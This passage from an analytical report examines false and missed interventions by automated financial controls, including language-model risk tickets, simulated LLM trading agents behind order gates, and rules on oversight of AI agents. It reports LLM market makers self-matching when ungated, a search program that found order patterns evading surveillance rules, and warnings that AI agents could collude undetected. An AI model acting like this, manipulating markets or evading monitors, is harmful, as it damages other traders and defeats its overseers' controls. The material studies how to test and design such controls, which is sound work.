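| Catches 1 of 20, with 1 false intervention | 50% | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.024 |
| Never intervenes | Undefined | 0% | Undefined | 0 |
| Always intervenes | 98% | 100% | 1 | 0 |

The very cautious system scores better than the example system on the first three measures but much worse on usefulness. The system that never intervenes scores zero on usefulness, which is a fairer result than its false-intervention rate of zero.

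The example system's usefulness depends on θ. It is 0.14 when θ is 0.2 and −0.012 when θ is 0.04, so an authority that disliked false interventions that much would do better to ignore the system. Alessi and Detken thought a θ below 0.5 was realistic for central banks. A bank that misses a boom can still cut interest rates and lend freely after the crash, whereas one that ends a boom because of a false alarm will face public anger. Even a bank that prevents a crash by acting on a correct warning may be criticised, since nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. They added that the financial crisis then under way might have raised the average θ.

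### Whether to include the base rate

Usefulness compares two percentages, so it doesn't show the base rate. In the example, one percentage point of missed interventions is a fifth of a period, and one point of false interventions is almost ten periods. Setting θ at 0.5 weights the two percentages equally, which gives each missed period 49 times the weight of each false intervention.

Sarlin (2013), in *On policymakers' loss functions and the evaluation of early warning systems*, proposed a version that takes the base rate into account and lets the authority give more weight to the cases that matter most to it, such as a crisis in a large economy. The base rate can change whether the example system is worth using. If a missed intervention and a false one are equally harmful, doing nothing is better, because it results in 20 mistakes and the system makes 51. The system is worth using only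 if a miss is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a false intervention, because it makes 49 false interventions and only 18 correct ones.

In a comment on Sarlin's paper, Alessi and Detken (2014) objected that small changes in the preference setting can change the result too much, making the measure hard to use for policy. For example, if the preference for avoiding misses applies to each period rather than to percentages, a setting of 0.98 gives a miss 49 times the weight of a false intervention. A setting of 0.99 gives it 99 times the weight, and few officials could say which of the two they meant.

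That is a good reason to avoid a scale from 0 to 1, but not to leave out the base rate. An authority or firm can state the ratio directly, for example that one missed crisis is as bad as 50 false interventions. It can then multiply the number of mistakes of each kind by their cost and compare the total with the cost of doing nothing. If it isn't sure of the ratio, it can report the range of ratios for which the system is worth using. For the example system, that range is about 2.7 to 465. Above 465, intervening in every period would be cheaper.

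Researchers can make a system appear to perform better on any of these measures by choosing its threshold after seeing the results. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, warn that thresholds chosen this way fit the past sample too closely and do worse on new data. Alessi and Detken's 2009 test was partly open to this problem. They calculated trends for each quarter from earlier data only, but they used all the booms from 1979 to 2002 to choose how extreme an indicator had to be before it gave a signal. They disclosed this, and the title of the 2011 published version includes the phrase "Quasi real time". Shu and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their models on data from before 2025 and testing them on 2025 data.

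### What a report has to state

A reader can compare one system's false-intervention rate with another's only if both reports give the following facts:

- The four counts: interventions that were needed and made, not needed but made, needed but missed, and neither needed nor made. With these, a reader can calculate either rate, the base rate and both of the economists' measures.
- What the report counts as an intervention. An alarm, a recommendation, a blocked order and a market halt need separate figures.
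- The unit, such as an order, a protocol, a day or an episode, and how the researchers treat repeated interventions with one cause.
- The standard for a needed intervention, including how long after the action they judged it and whether anybody had acted on the system's output in the meantime.
- How they averaged the results, and what they did with periods that had no interventions.
- How often the condition occurs in the market where the system will run, if this differs from the test data.
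- What each kind of error costs, or the range of cost ratios for which the system is better than doing nothing.
- When they set the thresholds, and on which data.
- A confidence interval for the false interventions and another for the misses, with the method used to allow for errors that come in clusters.

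## What measured false-intervention rates show

DeXposure-Claw's published results are detailed enough to check several of these items, and the checks change what its headline rate seems to mean. The system only advised a supervisor in a test on past data, so its "false interventions" are mistaken recommendations that nobody carried out.

### DeXposure-Claw's 29 weeks

The test used weekly snapshots from January to August 2025. Shu and colleagues scored 29 of them but could not score the last four, because scoring required data from the following four weeks. A recommendation counted as correct if the protocol was among the 5% with the largest dollar losses, a group that averaged about 283 protocols a week.

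They ran the system with three language models, all since superseded, and with and without the safety gates.

| Model that wrote the tickets | Rate with gates (95% interval) | Rate without gates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.7% (28% to 59%) | 44.8% (29% to 60%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.4% (22% to 53%) | 37.9% (24% to 53%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% (7% to 33%) | 15.5% (3% to 29%) |

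The difference between Opus and Sonnet could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). Gemini had a much lower rate, but it also intervened far less often and found fewer of the protocols that went on to lose the most. The gates made no clear difference with any of the models.

Two tickets illustrate these averages. The 24 March 2025 ticket, described earlier, was right about all three of its protocols. On 28 April the system again recommended reducing exposure to three protocols, the largest in its forecast. It cited a stress scenario in which the network would lose 22.14% of its exposure if the top protocol failed. That figure came from the system's own evidence, but none of the three protocols was among that month's biggest losers, most of which were small protocols.

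Two of the three protocols in the April ticket had also been in the March one. The system's argument was much the same both times, but the outcome was different. A stress scenario estimates how much damage a failure would do, but it is little help in predicting whether the protocol is about to lose exposure. A supervisor who checked every number in the April ticket would have found nothing wrong.

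Another language model graded the tickets from 1 to 5. It gave the March ticket a 4 and the April ticket a 3, although it had the list of correct answers. Across the test, the correlation between these grades and the accuracy of the interventions was 0.31, so a well-argued ticket is weak evidence that the intervention was correct.

### How the weeks were averaged

Shu and colleagues write that roughly 37% to 44% of the system's interventions are false. Arithmetic on their figures suggests that the true share may be much higher, though they do not say so themselves.

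Without gates, the Opus version intervened in 17 of the 29 weeks, and its false-intervention rate was 0.448, or 13 ÷ 29. The average would equal this if the false shares in the 17 weeks added up to 13 and the other 12 weeks counted as zero. In that case, the false share averaged over only the weeks with interventions would be 13 ÷ 17, or 76%. With gates, the same calculation gives 79% over 16 weeks. The gates would then have slightly lowered the reported rate while the interventions became slightly less accurate.

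Three other details support this reading:

- Multiplying each of the six rates in the table by 29 gives 13, 12⅔, 11, 10⅚, 5½ and 4½, allowing for rounding. Totals in whole sixths are what one would expect if each week's interventions named one, two or three protocols. Multiplying 0.448 by 17 gives about 7.62, which doesn't fit that pattern.
- The researchers compared the rate week by week with that of a version that never intervened. That comparison needs a number for weeks in which the rate is undefined.
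- An appendix table gives the version that never intervened a rate of 0.000.

But this is hard to reconcile with another result, that 56% of the ungated system's three top-ranked targets were right over all 29 weeks. Interventions should come from the top of the ranking, because the prompt reserves them for protocols with high risk scores. If every intervention had named the top three, and only 24% of those were right in the 17 weeks with interventions, more than 100% would have to be right in the other 12. The contradiction would disappear if tickets named only one or two protocols. Even then, the system must have been right about nearly all its top-ranked targets in the weeks when it did not intervene, and wrong about most of them when it did.

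The false share in the weeks with interventions could be about 45% or about 76%. The arithmetic supports the higher figure, but the ranking results are a good reason to doubt it. The project's code and weekly ticket logs would show which figure is correct.

The same uncertainty affects Gemini's rate. If weeks without interventions count as zero, its weekly false shares add up to 5½ with gates. If it intervened in seven weeks, its average false share in those weeks would also be 79%, and its apparent advantage over Opus would come entirely from the weeks in which it did not intervene.

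The paper's tests on damaged data seem to average the rate differently. In one test, the system made five interventions and had a rate of 0.267. Five interventions can fall in at most five different weeks, so an average over all 29 weeks that counted weeks without interventions as zero could not exceed 5 ÷ 29, or 0.172. Rates from different tables in the paper may therefore not be comparable.

One of these tests shows how much the rate can vary by chance. In their "severe" test, Shu and colleagues hid 80% of the links and protocol data. The rate was 0.541 with the data-health gate off and 0.400 with it on. But the health score stayed above the threshold every week, so the gate never closed and can't have caused the difference. Overall ticket precision was identical in both runs. Something else must have varied, perhaps the random simulation of future networks. The gap of 14 percentage points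 between these runs of effectively the same system is more than twice the gap between Opus and Sonnet.

### Comparison with simpler choices

A false share of 45% or 76% means little unless it is compared with that of a simple rule. For example, *Systemic Risk Radar* (Neela, 2025) tested a graph-based neural network that warns of market crises. For the dot-com crash, 61.3% of the network's warnings were correct and it missed no crisis cases. But its overall accuracy was also 61.3%, which is possible only if it gave a warning in every case. For the 2008 financial crisis, 82.3% of its warnings were correct, and it again warned every time. The false share fell from 39% to 18% only because crisis conditions were more common in the second test.

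The simplest comparison for DeXposure-Claw is choosing protocols at random. *DeXposure* (2025), which describes the underlying data, counts more than 4,300 protocols, but an item in the network can be either a protocol or a token. A random choice would be right 6.6% of the time if there were 4,300 candidates a week, or 5% of the time if the 283 protocols were exactly 5% of the candidates. About 93% to 95% of random recommendations would therefore be false, and DeXposure-Claw does better than that on either reading of its results.

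That standard is easy to meet, because a large protocol can lose many dollars in an ordinary month. A rule that always named the largest protocols would be a fairer comparison, but Shu and colleagues didn't test one. The closest they tested was a version of their system without a forecast, which was given a list of the ten largest protocols and chose from the current network. Its top-ranked target was right in 52% of the 29 weeks, compared with 55% for the full system, a difference of one week.

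With the forecast, the system could name more protocols at about the same accuracy, which is useful if a supervisor wants a longer list to watch. But its interventions were only about as accurate as the top choice of the version without a forecast if 55% of them were right, and much less accurate if 24% were. Neither figure is evidence that the strongest recommendations deserve more trust than a list of large protocols.

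### Order controls for AI trading agents

A simulator can test an order control more directly by running the same market with and without it. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) did this with two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the order book, its waiting orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any rejections, and replied with new orders.

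The models had one of two legitimate tasks, either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker. Some also received a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. The researchers then compared three conditions:

- No gate, apart from a basic limit on the agent's position.
- A per-order gate. It rejected any order larger than twice the normal quantity at the best price, any order at a third price level on the same side, and any order that would trade against the agent's own waiting order.
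- An aggregate gate, which added a cap on the total quantity waiting on each side, also at twice the normal quantity.

With a normal quantity of 10 lots, the per-order gate stops a 60-lot order but lets through six 10-lot orders at the same price. The aggregate gate accepts the first two 10-lot orders and rejects the other four.

Separate surveillance software checked the completed sessions for self-matches, in which an agent buys from itself, and for patterns resembling spoofing, which means placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. Neither model triggered an alert in the buying task. As market makers, the models triggered 15 alerts in 840 sessions across all conditions. All 15 were for self-matches in sessions without a gate.

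| Market maker | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
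| Haiku with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

The table leaves out Haiku's 240 market-making sessions with the per-order gate, which also had no alerts.

The gates stopped every self-match, but they also reduced Sonnet's trading. In matched sessions, the aggregate gate lowered Sonnet's two-sided trading by an average of 3.2 lots, or about 15%. Of the 89 orders it rejected, 63 broke the limit on price levels, 16 would have been self-matches and 9 broke the new cap on total quantity. If a rejection is necessary only when it prevents a self-match, 73 of the 89 were unnecessary, a false share of 82%. A firm that wanted the limit on price levels for other reasons would calculate a lower share from the same rejections.

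The reminder reduced Sonnet's self-matches with no detectable loss of trading. Haiku had few self-matches to begin with, and the reminder reduced its trading by about 2.8 lots per session with no detectable benefit.

### What zero alerts can hide

A gate can make an alert impossible. One surveillance rule in *TradeGauntlet* flags any group of waiting orders that totals at least three times the normal quantity, but the aggregate gate caps the total at twice that quantity. A count of zero alerts then confirms that the gate works, but it doesn't show how accurate the surveillance is or what the agent would do without the gate.

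Nandi and colleagues also used a search program to look for order patterns that would let a trader benefit from moving the price without triggering the surveillance rules. It found 24 such patterns, and the rules missed all of them in 2,400 new sessions. A detector trained on similar patterns caught every one, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker that often replaced its quotes.

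At a realistic base rate of one manipulative session in 1,000, the detector would raise about 150 false alerts for each correct one if the other sessions resembled that market maker's. It flagged none of the 400 sessions by the other four legitimate traders, so the share of alerts that were false would depend heavily on who was trading.

The gates also affected legitimate traders unevenly. A cap at twice the normal quantity had almost no effect on two programs that were buying a fixed amount. It reduced a patient market maker's volume by 31% but caused no detectable change in its profit, so lost volume alone would overstate the harm. A cap at the normal quantity did much more damage: one of the buying programs completed 20 percentage points less of its order, and two of the market makers were shut out almost entirely.

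These results come from a simple simulated market with one product. Both models came from the same company, and 7% to 8% of sessions were incomplete because the model gave an unreadable reply. The researchers wrote the gates, the surveillance rules and the legitimate trading programs themselves. The study is better evidence of how controls can mislead their owners than of how often they would do so on a real exchange.

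### Whether trading halts were needed

Researchers can study thousands of halts in real markets, but they have no agreed way to tell which were needed. One approach is to look at what the price did next. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) sorts the days on which Chinese stocks hit their daily limits by whether the price reversed or continued in the same direction at the next opening. A reversal suggests that traders had overreacted and that the limit stopped some of them from trading at a bad price. If the price continued in the same direction, the limit probably only delayed the move.

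*Short-term Market Reaction after Trading Halts in Chinese Stock Market* (2013) found that prices tended to recover after intraday halts that followed a fall, and attributed the recovery to panic before the halt. But as with the five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash, prices might have recovered anyway, or the halt may have caused the recovery by giving buyers time to arrive. The price record looks the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the halt was useful.

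Whether a halt helps also depends on why the price moved. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes moves that reflect new information from temporary ones. If a company reports a large loss, its shares should fall, and a halt only delays the new price. If a mistyped order causes the fall, a halt gives other traders time to notice and buy. A circuit breaker that measures only the size of the move responds the same way in both cases.

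A study of trading halts on EU exchanges between April and December 2016, using a sample of 10,000 financial instruments, found that prices were significantly less volatile after a halt. The halts didn't seem to make it harder for the market to find the right price, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive. The lower volatility is weak evidence by itself that halts calm markets, because a halt begins at an unusually volatile moment and trading would often become calmer without one.

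Hautsch and Horvath's study of US trading pauses, which did use a comparison group, found that the pauses helped the market find a price but did not calm trading. The two studies cover different rules and periods, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a halt can succeed by one standard and fail by another.

There is less evidence on market-wide halts. A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, found that US market conditions generally improved significantly after such halts, according to Global Trading. It also found no sign of a magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell and so help cause it. But market-wide halts are rare, and the same objection applies to comparisons of trading before and after them.

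China's experience in January 2016 suggests the opposite. Guillaumie and colleagues describe a new rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The index reached both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, within half an hour of the opening. The regulator then suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days.

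A magnet effect is a plausible explanation. Once the index had fallen 5%, a further drop of only two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, which gave investors a reason to sell at once. But the market was already under stress when the rule began, and nobody knows how far it would have fallen without the rule. China's case is a strong warning against setting two thresholds so close together, but it doesn't show that circuit breakers in general make crashes worse.

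Comparisons between countries have the same weakness. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers during the 1987 crash and some of the largest losses. But their markets also differed from others in many other ways.

### The missing counterfactual

Whether an intervention was needed depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe once the system has acted.

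The error this causes can be large. Suppose a system intervenes 15 times and ten of the interventions are needed, so five, or 33%, are false. Eight of the needed interventions prevent the harm completely, and in the other two cases some harm still occurs. An auditor who counts an intervention as needed only if harm followed will classify two as needed and 13, or 87%, as false. If the system had prevented the harm completely in all ten cases, the measured false share would be 100%, so a more effective control looks worse by this standard.

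Acting on a recommendation can also make it appear correct. If a supervisor persuaded investors to follow a DeXposure-Claw recommendation to reduce exposure, the exposure would fall and the recommendation could count as correct, even if the protocol had been sound.

### Ways to estimate what would have happened

In **shadow running**, the system makes decisions on live data but cannot carry them out, so staff can compare each decision with what happened next. DeXposure-Claw's test on past data worked similarly. The method measures false interventions well when they are common, but it takes a long time to measure how well the system detects rare dangers. If a dangerous condition occurs four times a year and the system detects all four, its true detection rate could still be as low as 40%. The firm also has to accept the harm the system would have prevented, unless its existing controls stay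 on. People may also behave differently once the system can act, as Chinese investors probably did when they knew a halt was near.

A firm can run old orders through a new limit and count how many it would have blocked. This works well for a single order but is less reliable when the block would have changed what other traders did. A simulator can model their reactions, but the result then depends on the model. In *TradeGauntlet*, the search program's best order pattern gained 2.84 units per session when prices reacted to orders as Microsoft's shares did, and nothing when they reacted as Apple's did. With another reasonable way of converting real prices into simulated ones, the gains were 1.52 for Microsoft and 0.88 for Apple.

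Without gates, patterns that had triggered no alerts on simulated prices triggered alerts in 16 to 23 of 30 periods on actual share prices. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), another simulation, found the two controls about equally effective at preventing falls when their settings matched. It warns against extending its argument for circuit breakers beyond individual stocks and falls caused by mistaken orders.

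If a circuit breaker halts trading in a stock that falls 10%, a stock that fell 10.1% may have been in much the same position as one that fell 9.9%, except that only the first was halted. Any later difference between them is then an estimate of the halt's effect.

Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, used near misses to study how a halt in one large stock affected others. A halt improved trading in other stocks in the same industry when the halted stock was falling, but made trading in other stocks worse when it was rising.

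Near misses can be misleading about how a halt affects the halted stock itself. A stock counts as a near miss only if it stopped falling before it reached the limit, so the group leaves out every stock that would have continued to fall. Near misses therefore look calmer than the halted stocks would have been without a halt, which makes halts look more harmful than they are. Brugler and Linton show that a bias of this general kind, caused by excluding part of the outcomes, affects a method that earlier studies often used. Near misses also provide little information about extreme cases, because a halt may have a very different effect after a 40% fall than after a 10% fall.

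A randomised trial uses chance to decide which cases receive an intervention, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by luck. The London exchange did something similar by ending the auction after each trading halt at a random moment within a 30-second period. Brugler and Linton used this to compare shorter and longer auctions during July and August 2011. Longer auctions made later trading in the stock worse after a price fall, but made no detectable difference after a rise. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a before-and-after comparison. Because every stock studied had been halted, the results can help decide how long a halt should last, but not whether to have one.

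A trading firm could run similar trials on warnings, review times and soft blocks. It could also release a random sample of blocked orders after limiting what each could lose. With losses capped at $500 an order, releasing 100 would cost at most $50,000. If 90 were sound, the share of such blocks that were false would probably be between 82% and 95%. The firm couldn't assume the same rate for its largest orders, such as a $444 billion basket like Citigroup's, which it could never safely release at random.

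Even a well-run trial can fail if the intervention affects the comparison group. Brugler and Linton found that halting one stock changed trading in others, and Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a stock's main exchange halted, trading nearly stopped on other exchanges that were still open. An experiment that halted a random half of all stocks and compared them with the other half would therefore measure only part of the effect. To avoid this, an exchange would have to randomise whole industries or whole days, leaving far fewer cases to compare.

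## What regulators require and how far they would let machines act

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires US brokers to reject orders that exceed a customer's credit threshold, and it has no exception for experiments. A broker that released a random sample of these orders to learn how many were sound could therefore break the law. It could still run a trial by adding a lower limit. If the threshold is $10 million, the broker could also block orders that would bring the customer's total to between $8 million and $10 million, and release one in ten of those at random. The result would apply only to orders in that range.

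### Orders that US brokers must stop

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers that can trade securities directly on an exchange or on an alternative trading system, a private market that matches orders, and to brokers that give customers this access. The rule doesn't cover futures, such as the 1,000 contracts in the earlier example of a typing mistake.

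Besides enforcing limits on credit, price and size, the broker has to block several other kinds of order, listed in the Code of Federal Regulations:

- orders that appear to be duplicates
- orders that break any legal requirement that applies before an order enters the market
- orders for securities that the customer isn't allowed to trade
- orders from people or accounts the broker hasn't authorised.

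In practice software has to run the checks, because they come before the order reaches the market. The rule also gives people a role, since surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after each trade and the broker must regularly review whether the controls work. These requirements apply whether a person or an AI agent wrote the order.

The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". It can use software from an outside vendor, but it can't let the customer set the limits, since the customer could raise them whenever they blocked a trade.

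JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes one exception. A broker may, by contract, give a client control of specific regulatory checks if the client is itself a broker, is better placed to make them and isn't trading for its own account. For example, the client may know that one of its own customers is a company director who can't trade that company's shares this month. The first broker can't hand over the credit and error checks this way, and it remains responsible for the checks it does hand over. This explanation comes from the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the staff's views and isn't a rule.

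The rule sets no numerical limits. It requires thresholds to be "appropriate" and the whole system to be "reasonably designed", so a broker may learn that its limit was too high only when the SEC investigates, as Merrill Lynch did with its limit of 5 million shares.

### What EU and UK law adds

The EU's regulation on algorithmic trading applies to the firms that run the algorithms and is more specific about what their controls must do. Its order limits, as given in Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry*, require price collars to work both on each order and over a set period. The check over a period addresses the weakness of collars that check each order separately. Other limits must stop orders of "uncommonly large" size or value, but the firm decides what is uncommon.

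The European Commission's text also requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue where it trades. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, information that Knight Capital's staff lacked in 2012. The regulation leaves the decision to cancel to the firm, so a button that a person has to press is enough.

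The European Commission requires the trader in charge of an algorithm, and risk staff who don't report to that trader, to monitor trading while the firm is sending orders. Their software must raise an alert within five seconds. The firm has no fixed deadline for responding, but it must act "as soon as possible", if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way.

Trading firms must also test whether staff with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency, including outside trading hours. This duty does not extend to exchanges such as the London Metal Exchange (LME), but such a test might have revealed that nobody there read the mailboxes its Hong Kong team was writing to at night.

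The procedure for releasing a blocked order deliberately covers only one trade and leaves the limit in place for everything else. The LME's staff, by contrast, suspended the price bands for the whole market. They could hardly have approved each nickel trade by hand, so an exchange would need an intermediate step, such as a wider band that a manager has to authorise.

These rules have changed little. The EU's article on order limits took effect on 3 January 2018 and was still unamended at the end of 2024. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU. The FCA handbook's version of the European Commission's chapter on resilient trading systems was last updated in October 2025. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls at firms that trade with their own money. The review found weaknesses in the yearly self-assessments that the regulation requires, and found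 that some compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people building the algorithms.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. In finance, the list covers software that assesses individuals' creditworthiness, or that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance. It doesn't include trading algorithms, exposure limits or market halts, so the requirement generally won't apply to the controls described here.

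The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for the listed uses to December 2027 at the latest. Either way, a bank may face a more detailed oversight duty under the Act for a €5,000 personal loan than for an algorithm that trades €500 million of shares. The law relies on the 2017 regulation to cover the algorithm, and that regulation was written before language models could trade.

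### International guidance on AI agents

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has tried to fill this gap with draft guidance. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) offers a non-binding "menu" of 12 practices. One concerns human oversight, which the FSB considers meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The LME's night team had authority over the price bands but had not been trained to recognise a disorderly market.

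To keep oversight from becoming a formality, the draft suggests that firms reward staff for the quality of their reviews and give the monitoring to people who didn't build the system. It also suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends, and agents that people keep overriding. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is careful. If an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 recommendations, a careful reviewer will approve 99.9% of them, and so will a careless one who misses the mistake but rejects one sound recommendation. Firms could tell the two apart with the planted errors described earlier.

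The FSB doesn't expect a person to approve every action. In one arrangement, "human-in-command", people decide how much autonomy an agent has and set the boundaries it acts within. In another, software helps with monitoring and people respond to its alerts. The draft's definition of a kill switch includes both a complete shutdown and a gradual handover from software to people. The gradual handover would suit a market maker that needs to keep hedging while it stops quoting.

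The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), a Reuters report, the FSB calls for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses. It also asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. For instance, a firm might require approval for any trade above $1 million and for any trade in a product the agent hasn't traded before.

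The FSB also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final text warns instead that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". The change is sensible because a trader told to sell a large holding by the end of the day normally knows from training and experience not to accept just any price. A firm that supervised an agent like an employee might give it the same instruction without setting a price limit in the software.

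The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks, argued in its reply to the draft guidance against turning the draft's practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. The objection is reasonable, since a $1 million trigger would constantly interrupt a large bank and might never affect a small one. GFMA's members would also avoid costs if the guidance stayed voluntary. A regulator could meet the objection by requiring each firm to set its own triggers and record them with its reasons.

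### How much autonomy officials expect

Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, went further than the FSB in accepting that machines will act alone. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a conference in June 2026, she said that relying on a person to approve every agent's action is "unlikely to be realistic". She expects the financial system to operate faster and more autonomously, under rules that weren't written with autonomous agents in mind. She concluded that it may need more sophisticated governance and accountability.

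In trading, Breeden worried mainly that agents might respond the same way to the same trigger and worsen a period of stress, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original ones. Human approval at each firm wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If agents at 100 firms all recommend selling the same bond for the same good reason, each firm's reviewer could approve a sale that is sensible on its own, and the combined sales could still cause a collapse.

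She listed three things to explore: whether markets are resilient enough, whether agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether authorities need safeguards, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She didn't propose a design for these safeguards, and designing them would be difficult. A switch that stopped only AI agents would require exchanges to know which orders came from agents, and it would also remove any buyers among them. Some shares fell to a penny in 2010 after many firms' systems paused at about the same time, and deliberately stopping agents across the market could have the same effect. A switch that stopped all trading would be an ordinary market halt with a new trigger.

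Firms would have little reason to build public goals into their agents unless their competitors had to do the same. An agent that held back from selling in a falling market, for example, would help everyone else but leave its own firm with a larger loss.

*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, examined how trading firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. According to Global Trading's report on the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall was concerned that "deep trading agents", which operate semi-autonomously and which traders may not fully understand, could amplify shocks or collude in ways that evade detection. He called for rigorous testing.

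In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, the reporter Les Commons wrote in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was again warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). The statements are compatible because the first described how firms were using AI and the second described what agents might do.

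Collusion would be particularly hard for the controls in this field to stop. Suppose two market makers' agents learn that keeping a gap of 4 cents between their buying and selling prices earns more than competing down to 2 cents. Every order would pass every limit on size, price and position. Only somebody comparing the two firms' behaviour over time could notice the pattern, and neither firm can see the other's system.

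The Bank as a whole favours increasing the safeguards as agents gain authority. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarises the committee's view that important financial functions still make limited use of agents. It also gives the results of an October survey by the Bank and the FCA:

| What the firm's agents may do | Share of firms answering the full survey |
|---|---|
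| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The categories overlap because a firm can have several agents. The survey covers financial services generally, so the 46% may mostly reflect agents that handle paperwork. Breeden said in June that trading firms were using autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research.

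Members of Parliament's Treasury Committee thought the Bank of England was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. In a letter reported in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), Breeden disagreed and pointed to the Bank's scenario analysis and simulations. One of these, Project Logos, has AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market to find out which design features lead them to herd. It could identify dangerous designs before firms use them, but like any simulated market, it can't establish how often agents would herd in real markets.

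The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, noted that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to align and control agents, both singly and in groups. Professional traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) also had doubts, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They have jobs to protect, but their point about relationships has some merit, because a trader negotiating a large trade may learn things from a phone call that no price feed contains. Their prediction that agentic traders are a long way off fits institutional trading better than retail trading, where many Robinhood customers already use agents.

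### Central bank support that starts automatically

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann argued on the economics site VoxEU in 2024 that a central bank that has to call a meeting before it lends may respond too late if agents can leave a market without buyers within minutes. Central banks often prefer to decide on emergency support case by case. The two suggested that central banks might instead need standing facilities that would provide support under preset rules as soon as stress reached a trigger.

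They also expected such a facility to prevent some crises. If a central bank committed to buying a government bond once its price had fallen 10%, a trading program that could profit only from a 20% fall would forecast no gain from joining the selling. In the best case, the commitment would deter enough selling that the central bank never had to buy anything.

Traders can also exploit a known trigger. If the bond is down 9%, a trader might sell heavily to push it past the trigger, then buy back at the lower price before the support raises it. Firms that count on support may also borrow more and hold less cash, which makes a crisis more likely. Central banks can reduce both problems by keeping the trigger vague, but then programs can't rely on it and the preventive effect weakens.

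The trigger could also fire by mistake. Severe crises are rare, so even an accurate trigger might cause more mistaken interventions than correct ones, and a corrupted price could set it off just as a mismatched update set off liquidations on Aave. The harm from a mistaken intervention depends on what the facility does. Buying $10 billion of bonds exposes the public to losses if the price keeps falling. Lending $10 billion overnight, against good collateral and at an interest rate above the market's, is much easier to undo. To act quickly without giving up its judgement, a central bank could let the software make the overnight loan and have officials decide the next morning whether to renew it. This would resemble pause-then-confirm, except that the software would supply money for a limited time instead of stopping trades.

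### Who answers for a mistake

Regulators have mostly punished the institution for a missed intervention. Knight, Merrill Lynch, Citigroup and the LME all faced penalties over controls that failed to stop harmful orders or a disorderly market. US law also requires a broker's chief executive to certify the controls every year. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for that certificate. The chief executive therefore answers for the system as a whole, but the certificate doesn't show who should have intervened in a particular incident. In Britain, Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if an AI strategy went wrong.

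A false intervention rarely leads to a penalty. Neither the US rule nor the EU regulation gives a customer a right to compensation when a broker blocks a sound order, so the customer has to rely on the contract. Suing an exchange is also difficult. The hedge fund Elliott and the trading firm Jane Street sought about $472 million from the LME for cancelling nickel trades in March 2022. The High Court in London ruled for the exchange in 2023, and Elliott lost its appeal in 2024. The courts considered whether the LME had acted lawfully, not whether cancelling the trades was the best decision.

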